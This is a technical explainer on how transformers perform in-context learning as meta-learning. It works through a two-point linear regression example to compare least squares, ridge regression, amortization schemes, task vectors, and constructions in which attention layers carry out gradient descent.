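# Transformers as meta-learners: how a forward pass turns examples into a predictor

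## Learning from examples without changing weights

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to do a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with the prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which a large language model completes with "dog". The prompt contains two labelled pairs and an unlabelled input, but no instruction to translate. If the pairs were singular and plural nouns instead, the model would produce a plural using the same weights.

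These networks are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. One explanation of how they learn from examples in a prompt is meta-learning, or learning to learn. On this account, training on many tasks has given the network a general procedure for learning from examples, and a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network's layers) applies that procedure to the examples in the prompt. This is a stronger claim than that prompts affect outputs, which Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* is true of every conditional model. The account has to explain how a network with fixed weights can infer a hidden rule from a few cases in a prompt and apply it to a new one.

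### Terms

A task is one input-output rule, together with the distribution of its inputs. A context is a set of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) from one task, written D for short. The query is the new input x whose label the model must predict. The network as a whole then computes a learner function

g(x, D; θ)

where θ stands for all the weights. With θ fixed, g is a learning procedure: data go in and a way of labelling new inputs comes out. Fix D as well and what remains is a predictor, an ordinary function from x to a label, of the kind that a conventional training run would produce. The conventional run would have used D to alter θ. Here D stays an input.

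Garg and colleagues define this ability precisely. A model can learn a class of functions in context, up to an error ε, if its average loss on the query is at most ε when the function, the example inputs and the query are all drawn at random from stated distributions. The definition does not depend on how the model got its weights, so a model with weights set by hand could meet it. It covers only the stated distributions, so a model that meets it may still perform poorly on others.

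### A two-point example

A simple family of tasks is enough to compare most of the learning rules that researchers have attributed to transformers. Each task is a line through the origin with noisy labels, y = wx + noise. The only task parameter, or number that fixes the task's rule, is the slope w. Both w and the noise are drawn from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the context is (1, 2), (2, 3) and the query is x = 3.

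Least squares gives the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples. For a line through the origin, that slope is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². Here it is (2 + 6) / (1 + 4) = 1.6, so the prediction at x = 3 is 1.6 × 3 = 4.8.

Ridge regression minimises the same sum plus a penalty λw², which pulls the slope towards zero. The slope becomes Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ). With λ = 1, it is 8/6, about 1.33, and the prediction is 4.0.

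A gradient step changes w a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. From w = 0, one step of size 0.1 on half the summed squared error gives w = 0.8 and a prediction of 2.4. With more steps of that size, w converges to the least-squares value of 1.6.

The posterior is the probability distribution over w that Bayes' rule gives when it combines the examples with the prior, the distribution from which w was drawn. Here the posterior is normal, with mean 8/6 and variance 1/6. Its mean equals the ridge slope because, as Zhao sets out, for linear tasks with a normal prior centred on zero and normal noise, ridge regression gives the posterior mean exactly when the penalty equals the noise variance divided by the prior variance. That ratio is 1 in this example. If the labels were noisier, the penalty would have to be larger, and the examples would have less influence on the estimate.

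The line y = x + 1 passes through both points and, like ridge regression, predicts 4 at x = 3. This agreement is a coincidence, and at x = 10 the line predicts 11 while ridge regression predicts 13.3. No task in this family has an intercept, so a learner suited to the family should fit a line through the origin and treat the misfit as noise. Zhao makes the general point that many rules can agree on every example in a finite context but disagree at the query, so the examples alone rarely determine the answer. The learner also needs assumptions about which tasks are likely, and a trained network gets these from its training.

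### Meta-training

Meta-training means training one network over many tasks so that it predicts well on a new task from that task's examples. Each round draws a task at random, draws a sequence of labelled examples from it, has the network predict each label from the examples before it, and adjusts θ to reduce the error. The objective is to choose θ to minimise

E [ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( g(xᵢ, Dᵢ₋₁; θ), yᵢ ) ]

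where Dᵢ₋₁ holds the first i − 1 examples (D₀ is empty), ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, and E averages over tasks and over the examples drawn from them. On the sequence above, the network would have to predict 2 from x = 1 with no examples at all, then 3 from x = 2 with one example, then the label at x = 3 with two. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, write a variant that scores only a query that follows a complete context.

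Averaging the loss over tasks forces the network to use the context. Since w changes from one sequence to the next, no single slope stored in θ can give a low loss. For the lines above, the best prediction that ignores D is zero everywhere, and the network can do better only if its output depends on the examples. θ can usefully store only what the tasks have in common. Mittal and colleagues compare this to modelling how objects move on different planets, where the laws of motion are the same and only the gravitational constant needs estimating afresh. In their example, ordinary training would fit a separate model to each planet and ignore the shared laws.

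Garg and colleagues trained a transformer this way on noiseless linear functions of 20 inputs, starting from scratch and using no text. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. After 500,000 training steps, its normalised squared error on new functions was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error with 20. Recall of training tasks cannot explain the transformer's accuracy, because even the closest match among the roughly 32 million slope vectors used in training would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new task.

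Most functions that take a context and a query and return a label don't learn anything. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) propose classifying as learning algorithms those whose predictions improve as the set of examples grows. Ridge regression meets this criterion on the running example. Its expected squared error at x = 3, measured against the true line, falls from 9 with no examples to 4.5 after an example at x = 1, and to 1.5 after a second at x = 2. The error of a function that always returns zero stays at 9. Ridge regression improves only on average, since a single inaccurate label can make a particular prediction worse.

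This test measures behaviour, so it does not establish the mechanism or how far the learning extends. Kirsch and colleagues distinguish networks that improve with examples only on tasks much like their training tasks from networks that also improve on quite different ones. In their experiments, which kind a network became depended on the number of training tasks.

### What a transformer computes

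A transformer represents each token in its input sequence as a vector. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and numbers or lists of numbers in regression experiments. Researchers have encoded examples in several ways. Garg and colleagues alternate inputs and labels, as in x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. Kirsch and colleagues combine each input with the previous input's label in one token. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call this scheme delayed feedback. They contrast it with synchronous feedback, in which each input shares a token with its own label and a placeholder replaces the query's label.

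Each position in the sequence has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers. Every layer adds to it the output of attention, which moves information between positions, and the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, later layers can use what earlier ones computed, and a stack of layers can carry out a procedure with several steps.

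Attention works as follows. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position j into a key kⱼ, a value vⱼ and an attention query qⱼ (an internal vector, distinct from the query x of the task). The output at position t is

Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, with aₜⱼ = exp(kⱼ·qₜ) / Σᵣ exp(kᵣ·qₜ)

where the sums run over positions up to and including t. The function that turns the scores kⱼ·qₜ into the coefficients aₜⱼ is the softmax. It makes them positive and makes them add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values, with most of the weight on the keys that match best. Working transformers also rescale the scores and run several such heads side by side. The restriction to earlier positions means that the prediction for each example can depend only on what came before it, and one forward pass therefore yields every prediction that the meta-training objective needs.

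Much of the theory drops the softmax. The output is then Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·qₜ), and the terms can be regrouped:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·qₜ) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) qₜ = Wₜqₜ

In the simplest form of linear attention, the matrix Wₜ sums the products of the values and keys seen so far, and each new token adds one more product. Irie and Gershman describe Wₜ as the weights of a second, small network, which the first network updates as it processes the sequence.

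In the running example, the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are their labels 2 and 3, and the attention query is 3. Softmax attention puts about 95% of the weight on the second example and returns 2.95. It can't return more than 3, the largest label in the context. Linear attention computes W = 2·1 + 3·2 = 8 and returns 24. That is a poor prediction, but 8 is the numerator of both standard solutions, and a gradient step from w = 0 is proportional to it, which makes linear attention convenient for theorists. However, Wₜ stays the same size as the context grows, and without the softmax a layer can no longer pick one item sharply out of many. Irie and Gershman report that the basic linear transformer performs well below the softmax version in practice, though later variants do better. Theorems about linear attention therefore don't automatically apply to the models in common use.

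Irie and Gershman call trained weights slow and the entries of Wₜ fast. The distinction also applies to softmax transformers if "fast" covers all the activations, which are everything the network computes from its current input, including keys, values and the contents of the residual stream. The slow weights θ change only in training, so all in-context learning happens in the activations, which differ for every prompt.

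### From learning to learn to GPT-3

The idea is much older than the transformer. In the thesis *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms captures learning, and that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it and improving its strategies for solving it. He drew on symbolic programs and genetic algorithms as well as neural networks, and conceded that the computers of the day were too weak to demonstrate the idea.

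The version with frozen weights came soon after. Irie and Gershman trace it to Cotter and Conwell, who advocated "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and to Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained an LSTM to do regression from examples. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state forward. *Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (2023) describes learning at two levels. While the network processes a task's examples, its weights stay fixed and its hidden state carries the information needed for later predictions. Backpropagation across tasks changes the weights, and therefore the learning program itself. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which extended the approach from labelled examples to rewards, stresses that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights.

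In all this work researchers built the tasks on purpose, whereas Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then gave it tasks through its prompt alone. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as its input could hold. Brown and colleagues called the adaptation within a forward pass the inner loop and pre-training the outer loop, and they likened this structure to that of Hochreiter and colleagues. Irie and Gershman find the result unsurprising because next-token prediction has the form of meta-training with delayed feedback, in which the correct token arrives as the next input after every guess. Whether text also supplies the right variety of tasks is a separate question.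 Brown and colleagues used "meta-learning" only for the two-loop structure, and left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training.

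## Three ways to turn examples into a predictor

Two networks can compute the same learner function and organise the work differently. One might estimate the slope of a line from the context, store it, and multiply it by whatever query arrives. Another might compare the query with every example and never compute a slope. Mittal and colleagues describe such differences by splitting the learner function into two stages:

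prediction = f(x, g(D))

Here g, written with one argument, stands for only the first stage, which receives the examples but not the query. The second stage, f, receives the query and the output of g. Either stage can be learned or fixed in advance, and meta-training adjusts the learned parts. Mittal and colleagues call this amortization because training does the work of inference once, and each new task then needs only a forward pass. They distinguish three kinds.

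| Kind | First stage, g | What the examples become | Second stage, f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | learned | weights of the predictor | fixed form, such as a linear function |
| Explicit | learned | a learned summary of the task | learned network |
| Implicit | fixed: passes on all the examples or a sample | nothing new | learned network, usually a transformer |

### Parametric amortization

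A parametric model turns the examples into the weights of a predictor whose form the designer chose. For the context (1, 2), (2, 3), g could output the ridge slope 8/6, and f would multiply it by the query 3 to give 4.0. Conventional training also produces weights for a fixed form, but its g is plain gradient descent, which uses no information from other tasks.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) keeps gradient descent and learns where it should start. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write one step of adaptation as

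w′ = w₀ − α∇L(w₀)

where L is the loss on the task's examples and α the step size. Meta-training chooses w₀ so that w′, after the step, has a low loss on fresh examples from the same task. Since w′ already contains a gradient, improving w₀ requires the gradient of a gradient. For lines through the origin, the best starting slope is the average slope of the family. If the slopes were spread around 1 instead of 0, a step of size 0.1 on the two-point context would go from 1 to 1.3 and predict 3.9, against 2.4 from a start at 0.

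A learned optimizer replaces the update rule itself. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) trained a small LSTM that takes in a gradient and outputs the change to make to a weight. The same LSTM updates every weight separately, with a separate memory for each, so it can handle models with tens of thousands of weights. After training on a digit classifier with one layer of 20 hidden units, it beat standard optimizers such as Adam on that classifier, and it still beat them when the classifier had 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer. Switching the classifier's activation function from a sigmoid to a ReLU changed the course of training too much for the LSTM to work.

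A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In Ha, Dai and Le's *Hypernetworks* (2016), the input was a learned description of a layer or the current state of a recurrent network. One of their hypernetworks had 4,240 parameters and expanded a four-number description into 12,544 weights of a digit classifier. The classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% with ordinary weights. Mittal and colleagues instead use the term for a network that takes a task's dataset as input and outputs a predictor's weights. Text-to-LoRA generates weight changes from a written task description.

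Replacing gradient steps with a single pass can save a lot of time when the model is used. In a comparison by Mittal and colleagues, MAML took 100 gradient steps and about 0.4 seconds to reach a loss of 44.7, while a parametric model reached a loss of about 16 in a single pass of 0.05 seconds.

### Explicit amortization

An explicit model learns both stages. In the planets example, f would contain the laws of motion and g would supply something equivalent to the gravitational constant. For the two-point context, g could return Σxᵢyᵢ = 8 and Σxᵢ² = 5, and f could compute 3 × 8/(5 + 1), which is again 4.0.

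The conditional neural process, which Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Conditional Neural Processes*, is the standard example:

rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ), r = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ, prediction = f(x, r)

The encoder h processes each example separately, and the model averages the results into a summary r, which has a fixed size (128 numbers in the regression experiments) and does not depend on the order of the examples. The decoder f takes r and the query and produces a mean and a variance for the label. Adding an example only requires updating the average. The total computation grows with the number of examples plus the number of queries, whereas comparing every query with every example would make it grow with the product of the two numbers.

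Averaging also loses information. If the context contained each of the two points twice, r would be the same, but the ridge slope would rise from 1.33 to 1.45 because the extra data would reduce the penalty's effect. *Attentive Neural Processes* (2019) suggests that the model underfits because the average gives every example the same weight, which makes it hard for the decoder to learn which examples matter for a particular query. It proposes using attention to weight the examples for each query. The summary then depends on x, so no single summary serves all queries.

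*Spectral Transformer Neural Processes* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compares such models by the log-likelihood of the true labels, where higher is better. On one family of smooth random functions, the conditional neural process scored 0.26, a version with attention 0.79, and a transformer version 1.39. In the transformer version, according to *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes* (2026), information also passes between the examples before the prediction. On sawtooth waves, attention raised the score from −0.16 to 1.04, but the transformer version stayed at −0.16 even though it also had access to the query.

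### Implicit amortization

Ordinary in-context learning is implicit. The examples go into the transformer unchanged, along with the query, and f does the rest of the computation. On the two-point context, f could weight each label by x·xᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + 1). The weights are then 0.5 and 1, and the prediction is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4.0. This computation never produces a slope. Mittal and colleagues note that in a trained implicit model it is hard to tell which activations describe the dataset and which belong to the prediction.

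Terminology varies between authors. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also describes adaptation as a map from context to parameters followed by a prediction, but it discusses MAML under implicit adaptation because nobody specifies MAML's map by hand. Mittal and colleagues count MAML as parametric because it produces a set of adapted weights.

### Why the query matters to the split

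The three computations that returned 4.0 are all ridge regression. They agree on every context and query, so no test of outputs could distinguish them. Yao and colleagues prove a wider equivalence. For models with squared loss, fixed features and a linear last stage, they show that adapting parameters explicitly and routing information implicitly both amount to kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that works from similarities between cases.

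The two-stage formula doesn't determine how the computation is divided between g and f either. Mittal and colleagues point out that f could do any work that g does. But g can't do work that involves the query, because it has no access to the query. They therefore assign every computation that doesn't depend on the query to g, and the rest to f.

This convention separates what a network can reuse from what it must recompute for each query. The slope 8/6 is the same for every query, so once g has produced it, predictions no longer require the examples. A researcher could also read the slope from one run or insert it into another. The weights 0.5 and 1, however, hold only for x = 3. If a network computes only such weights, it has no set of task parameters for a researcher to find, even if it predicts well.

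Task parameters must be independent of the query, but this is not sufficient, since a g that merely copies D is also independent of the query. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a transformer that takes the labelled rows of a table as its context. It can store the keys and values of those rows and reuse them for later queries, which made prediction ten to a thousand times faster in a test with 50,000 labelled rows. The store is independent of the query, but it grows with the number of rows, so it is closer to a processed copy of the dataset than to a summary. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that an ensemble of ten models would need about 469 GB for keys and values, compared with 234 MB for the fixed-size states of recurrent models.

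### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that a transformer builds a predictor from its examples has a weak and a strong reading. *Transformers as Algorithms* (Li, Ildiz et al., 2023) defines the predictor as the function of x obtained by holding D fixed, and notes that this loses no generality. Any function of x and D yields a predictor this way, including one that copies the label of the nearest example or ignores the examples altogether. The definition is useful because it lets Li and colleagues treat meta-training as a search among learning algorithms and derive bounds on the error. But under this definition, no experiment could refute the claim that a transformer builds a predictor, and the claim implies nothing about the steps inside the network.

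On the strong reading, the network first computes task parameters from the examples and then applies them to the query. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) write this for language models as T([D, x]) = f(x; A(D)), where T is the transformer, D is the set of examples, x is the query, and A(D) is a vector computed without the query. The network could work differently, since attention gives it access to both the examples and the query at every layer. To enforce the separation, they computed the vector with a dummy query and inserted it into a run that contained the real query and no examples. Over 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of their usual accuracy, compared with 10–20% when they had neither examples nor vector.

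A single vector may not be enough for every task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector acts like one representative example, in which case it should fail when the context holds many unrelated pairs. Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, tested word inflections and one set of word pairings. Vectors extracted from the model reached at most 6% accuracy on inflections in the forward direction, compared with 67–89% for ten examples in the prompt. A richer learned representation matched the prompt on these inflections but could not compress memorised pairings. The strong claim may therefore hold for some tasks and not others, even within one model, and whether it holds depends on how much the task parameters are allowed to contain.

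### Refinement over mini-batches

Parametric and explicit models satisfy the strong claim by construction, so their results give some idea of how much the constraint reduces performance. Mittal and colleagues trained models of all three kinds, using eight-layer transformers that could read at most 100 observations at a time. One family of tasks was linear regression with 100 unknown coefficients. Others used images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FashionMNIST). Each of these tasks scrambled the pixels with a new random projection and reassigned the labels, sometimes merging classes, so a model could not succeed by remembering what a 4 looks like. The ImageNet tasks drew photographs from 100 classes and regrouped the labels in the same way. The researchers evaluated all the models on new tasks.

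To get past the limit of 100 observations, the models worked through the data in mini-batches. A parametric or explicit model starts from a learned initial state, which is a set of weights or a summary, and revises it after each batch. An implicit model has no such state, so it revises its prediction for the particular query:

ŷₖ₊₁ = r(x, ŷₖ, Bₖ)

where r is the transformer and Bₖ the current batch. Training rewarded each revision for its immediate improvement alone. With one step, the implicit model is an ordinary in-context learner.

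The table gives the squared loss for regression and the percentage of wrong labels for images after 1, 5 and 10 steps. Parametric and explicit models could receive the examples, the gradient of the loss on them, or both.

| Model | Input | Linear regression | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | examples | 14.8 / 6.2 / 4.7 | 24.9 / 12.4 / 9.7 | 43.0 / 13.3 / 12.3 |
| Parametric | examples | 16.3 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 43.9 / 35.5 / 36.6 | 90.8 / 95.2 / 93.2 |
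| Parametric | gradients | 51.3 / 4.1 / 0.5 | 76.2 / 48.6 / 39.7 | 88.5 / 83.1 / 83.4 |
| Explicit | examples | 19.7 / 2.6 / 2.4 | 89.2 / 88.7 / 88.8 | chance |
| Explicit | both | 24.4 / 2.6 / 2.1 | 72.5 / 67.1 / 75.1 | chance |

More steps usually helped, but each step also brought new data, so ten steps process ten times as many examples as one. The implicit model's improvement on MNIST from 24.9% to 9.7% therefore shows that a model with a short context can make use of a large dataset, but not that processing the same examples again is useful. Using several short contexts also takes less computation than using one long one. The computation for attention grows with the square of the context length, so ten batches of 100 need about a tenth as much as a single batch of 1,000.

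The parametric model did best on regression, where its fixed linear form was exactly right. The implicit model did far better on images, but this isn't a clean test of the strong claim, since the parametric model could output only a linear classifier while the implicit model had a whole transformer as f. The explicit model's failure on ImageNet is more puzzling, because its f was a trainable network that could in principle have represented the parametric model's linear predictor, yet it generally did worse than the parametric model. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to training, since g has to keep adapting as changes in f alter the summary f needs. If they are right, the failure is evidence that such models are hard to train, and it remains unclear whether a summary could hold enough information.

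On the simpler tasks, the parametric model usually did worse with gradients alone than with raw examples. Many different datasets give the same gradient, so a model given only gradients cannot reproduce a method such as the closed-form solution of least squares. On harder problems, gradients worked better. After ten steps, parametric models trained on ImageNet tasks had an error of 14.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with gradients and 28.8% with examples. For explicit models on FashionMNIST, gradients reduced the error from 88.2% to 56.4%, while examples alone left it at about 90%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that when there are many parameters to infer, a gradient is a more reliable guide to which way to move them. An implicit model doesn't expose any task parameters, so such a gradient can't be computed from outside, and any gradient step has to happen within the model's layers.

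## How attention layers can carry out gradient descent

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a single layer of linear attention can take a gradient step on the examples in its context. They wrote out weights that do this and compared them with weights learned in training. The construction works because a gradient step can be written as a change to the data instead of a change to the model.

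### From a gradient to attention weights

For a line through the origin, half the summed squared error on the context and its gradient are

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)², dL/dw = Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

A step of size η from a starting slope w₀ changes the slope by

Δw = −η Σᵢ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

An attention layer can't store the new slope in its fixed weights. But the error on example i after the step can be regrouped:

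(w₀ + Δw)xᵢ − yᵢ = w₀xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ)

The right-hand side is the error of the old slope on a changed label. Subtracting Δw·xᵢ from each label has the same effect on the errors as changing the slope by Δw, and a layer can change the labels because they are in the residual stream.

Each context token holds an input and its label, (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query's token holds x and, in place of the unknown label, −w₀x, the negative of the starting prediction. The layer then needs these matrices (a semicolon separates the rows):

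| Vector | Matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key of context token i | [1, 0; 0, 0] | (xᵢ, 0) |
| Attention query of token j | [1, 0; 0, 0] | (xⱼ, 0) |
| Value of context token i | [0, 0; w₀, −1] | (0, w₀xᵢ − yᵢ) |

The value is the current error on an example, and the product of key and attention query is xᵢxⱼ. A last matrix multiplies the layer's output by η. What the layer adds to token j is therefore

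η Σᵢ (0, w₀xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢxⱼ = (0, −Δw·xⱼ)

Each context label becomes yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ, as required. The last entry of the query's token becomes −(w₀ + Δw)x, and multiplying it by −1 gives the updated prediction. For inputs with several components, an identity matrix replaces the 1. Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so their output matrix multiplies by η/n.

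On the running example, with w₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, two such layers do the following:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Query token | Implied slope | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1.2) | (2, 1.4) | (3, −2.4) | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.8) | (2, 0.6) | (3, −3.6) | 1.2 | 3.6 |

In layer 1, the values are −2 and −3 and the keys are 1 and 2, so their products sum to −8. Multiplying this sum by 0.1 and by each token's own input gives changes of −0.8, −1.6 and −2.4. Layer 2 therefore receives labels of 1.2 and 1.4, which are the residuals for a slope of 0.8. Their products with the keys sum to 1.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 4, half the previous magnitude, so the slope rises by 0.4. Each layer halves the distance to the least-squares slope of 1.6, because a step multiplies that distance by 1 − ηΣxᵢ² = 0.5. A third layer would predict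 4.2. With any step size above 0.4, the predictions would diverge.

No token contains the slope in the table, so it is only implied. The construction also requires that the query's token supply no key or value. Breaking this requirement would make no difference in layer 1, because the query token's last entry is 0 there. But layer 2 would use −2.4 as the label of an example at x = 3, and the prediction would fall to 1.44.

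### Whether training finds these weights

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless linear functions of ten inputs, with ten examples per context. They compared it with one gradient descent step from zero weights, using the step size that gave the lowest average loss. On 10,000 new tasks, the two methods made almost the same predictions, and those predictions changed in almost the same way when the query changed.

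The trained weight matrices also matched the constructed ones after correction for an arbitrary scale factor, and a layer with weights halfway between the two had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the predictions of the trained layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. This is unusually direct evidence of a mechanism, though for a very small model. Near-perfect agreement required training on a few thousand distinct tasks.

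Three papers from 2023 explain the match by proving that such a step is the best a single layer can do: *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues), *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma), and *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett). All three study one layer of single-head linear attention, with squared loss and normally distributed inputs.

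| | Inputs | Task parameters | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | N(0, Σ) | N(0, I) | none | the lowest loss belongs to one preconditioned gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, I) | N(0, I) | normal | the lowest loss belongs to one plain gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, Σ) | N(0, Σ⁻¹) | normal | the lowest loss belongs to one preconditioned step |
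| Zhang and colleagues | N(0, Λ) | N(0, I) | none | training converges to one preconditioned step |

The proof by Mahankali and colleagues shows why the layer stops at one step. They rewrite the training loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied weight vector and the ridge regression solution. Training thus pushes the layer towards ridge regression, but the layer can't reach it. In the running example, ridge regression divides Σxᵢyᵢ by Σxᵢ² + 1, which differs from context to context, whereas the layer multiplies Σxᵢyᵢ by the same η every time. The best η is the fixed number that does least badly on average. For standard normal inputs with d components and noise of variance σ², their formula works out to

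η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²)

For lines with two examples and noise of variance 1, this is 0.2, so the layer would predict 4.8 on the running example. That equals the least-squares answer only because Σxᵢ² happens to be 5 in this context.

When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, no single step size suits them all. A preconditioner gives each direction its own. In the result of Ahn and colleagues, which uses the averaged loss, the best multiplier for a direction in which the inputs have variance λᵢ is

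1 / (λᵢ + (λᵢ + Σₖλₖ)/n)

With variances of 4 and 1 and ten examples, the multipliers are about 0.20 and 0.63. As the number of examples grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The extra term makes the step smaller when there are few examples. Training fits the multipliers to the distribution of contexts, and because they are part of the trained weights, they don't change from one context to the next.

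Mahankali and colleagues also considered nonlinear training tasks, such as labels from randomly weighted neural networks. Under certain symmetry conditions, the best single layer still takes a gradient step on a linear regression loss. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels. The one-layer theorems therefore reflect the limits of a linear layer as much as the effect of the training tasks.

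The loss is not convex, so training could in principle stall at weights that don't minimize it. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes that Ahn and colleagues identified the best weights without proving that training converges to them, while Zhang and colleagues proved convergence. Their proof concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the loss averaged over infinitely many tasks. It assumes that the weights start small, with most blocks at zero, and it merges the key and query matrices into one. Merging them can matter because, according to the same paper, merged and separate matrices can follow markedly different paths in training.

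### Where the learned step fails

The trained layer relies on a step size that suited its training inputs, whereas a least-squares solver recomputes its answer from whatever inputs it receives. Zhang and colleagues worked out the consequences of this difference.

With long contexts in training and at test, the layer still works if the labels are noisy, the task parameters come from a different distribution than in training, or the query comes from a different distribution than the examples. If the labels are a nonlinear function of the inputs, its predictions approach those of the best linear predictor. But if all the inputs become c times larger, its predictions become c² times too large, while least squares would be unaffected.

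Varied training data doesn't solve the problem for a single layer. Zhang and colleagues drew a new set of input variances for each context from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Training still converged to the best available weights, but those weights apply the same preconditioner to every context. Even with unlimited examples, the average prediction was a third of the correct value.

The length of the training contexts also causes an error that longer contexts at test time don't remove. If each training context had N examples with d-dimensional standard normal inputs, the layer's prediction converges to N/(N + d + 1) times the correct one as it receives more examples. With d = 20, that is about 49% of the correct value for N = 20 and 95% for N = 400.

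Larger models are more robust, though not fully. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, with softmax and MLPs, on functions of 20 inputs. Models trained on one input distribution coped with inputs whose variances differed but stayed moderate, and failed when those variances were four or nine times larger. Training on varied distributions helped, but the models still did worse than least squares at the largest variances. Their errors also jumped when a context was longer than any in training. The researchers suspect the position encodings, the vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence, caused this because training had never adjusted them for later positions.

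### Softmax attention

The softmax complicates the construction because it makes the output a weighted average of the values. In experiments, von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step on regression, but two heads came much closer. They explain this with the approximation exp(a) ≈ 1 + a for a small score a. The construction needs the linear term a, and a second head can subtract the 1. The trained weights of the two heads showed this cancellation.

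For ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, the cancellation is exact because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) tested this on an update rule for learning from rewards. A model with two ReLU heads learned the rule, while a model with one remained far from matching it.

With long contexts, one softmax head may be enough. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that softmax attention approaches a linear counterpart as the context grows, and uses this to extend results about training from linear to softmax attention. For normal inputs, this happens because weighting xᵢ drawn from N(0, 1) by exp(a·xᵢ·x) moves their mean to ax. The weighted average of the labels wxᵢ then tends to w·ax, which is linear in x and equals the correct label wx when a = 1. The context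 must be long enough to contain inputs near ax. Such inputs are rare for a query at x = 3, and with only the two examples of the running context, the same head returned 2.95.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, interpret softmax attention as a different kind of gradient descent, suited to classification. Suppose that a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero, so that every class is equally likely. One gradient step on the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, gives the class scores

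(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

where yᵢ is a vector with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere. Terms that are the same for every class cancel when the scores become probabilities. Each example in effect votes for its own class, with a weight of xᵢ·x, which linear attention can compute.

Replacing xᵢ·x with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, is equivalent to taking the gradient step on nonlinear features of the inputs. This is kernel gradient descent. For inputs of length 1, a common kernel of width s can be rewritten as

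exp(−|xᵢ − x|²/2s²) = exp(−1/s²) · exp(xᵢ·x/s²)

The second factor is the numerator of the softmax. Dragutinović and colleagues treat the denominator as part of the learning rate, which becomes smaller when many examples lie close to the query. They trained one-layer models on points on a sphere, where each point belonged to the nearest of several hidden class vectors. The linear and softmax models each behaved like the corresponding gradient step. The softmax model did better on harder versions of the task, and this advantage required both the kernel and the adaptive learning rate.

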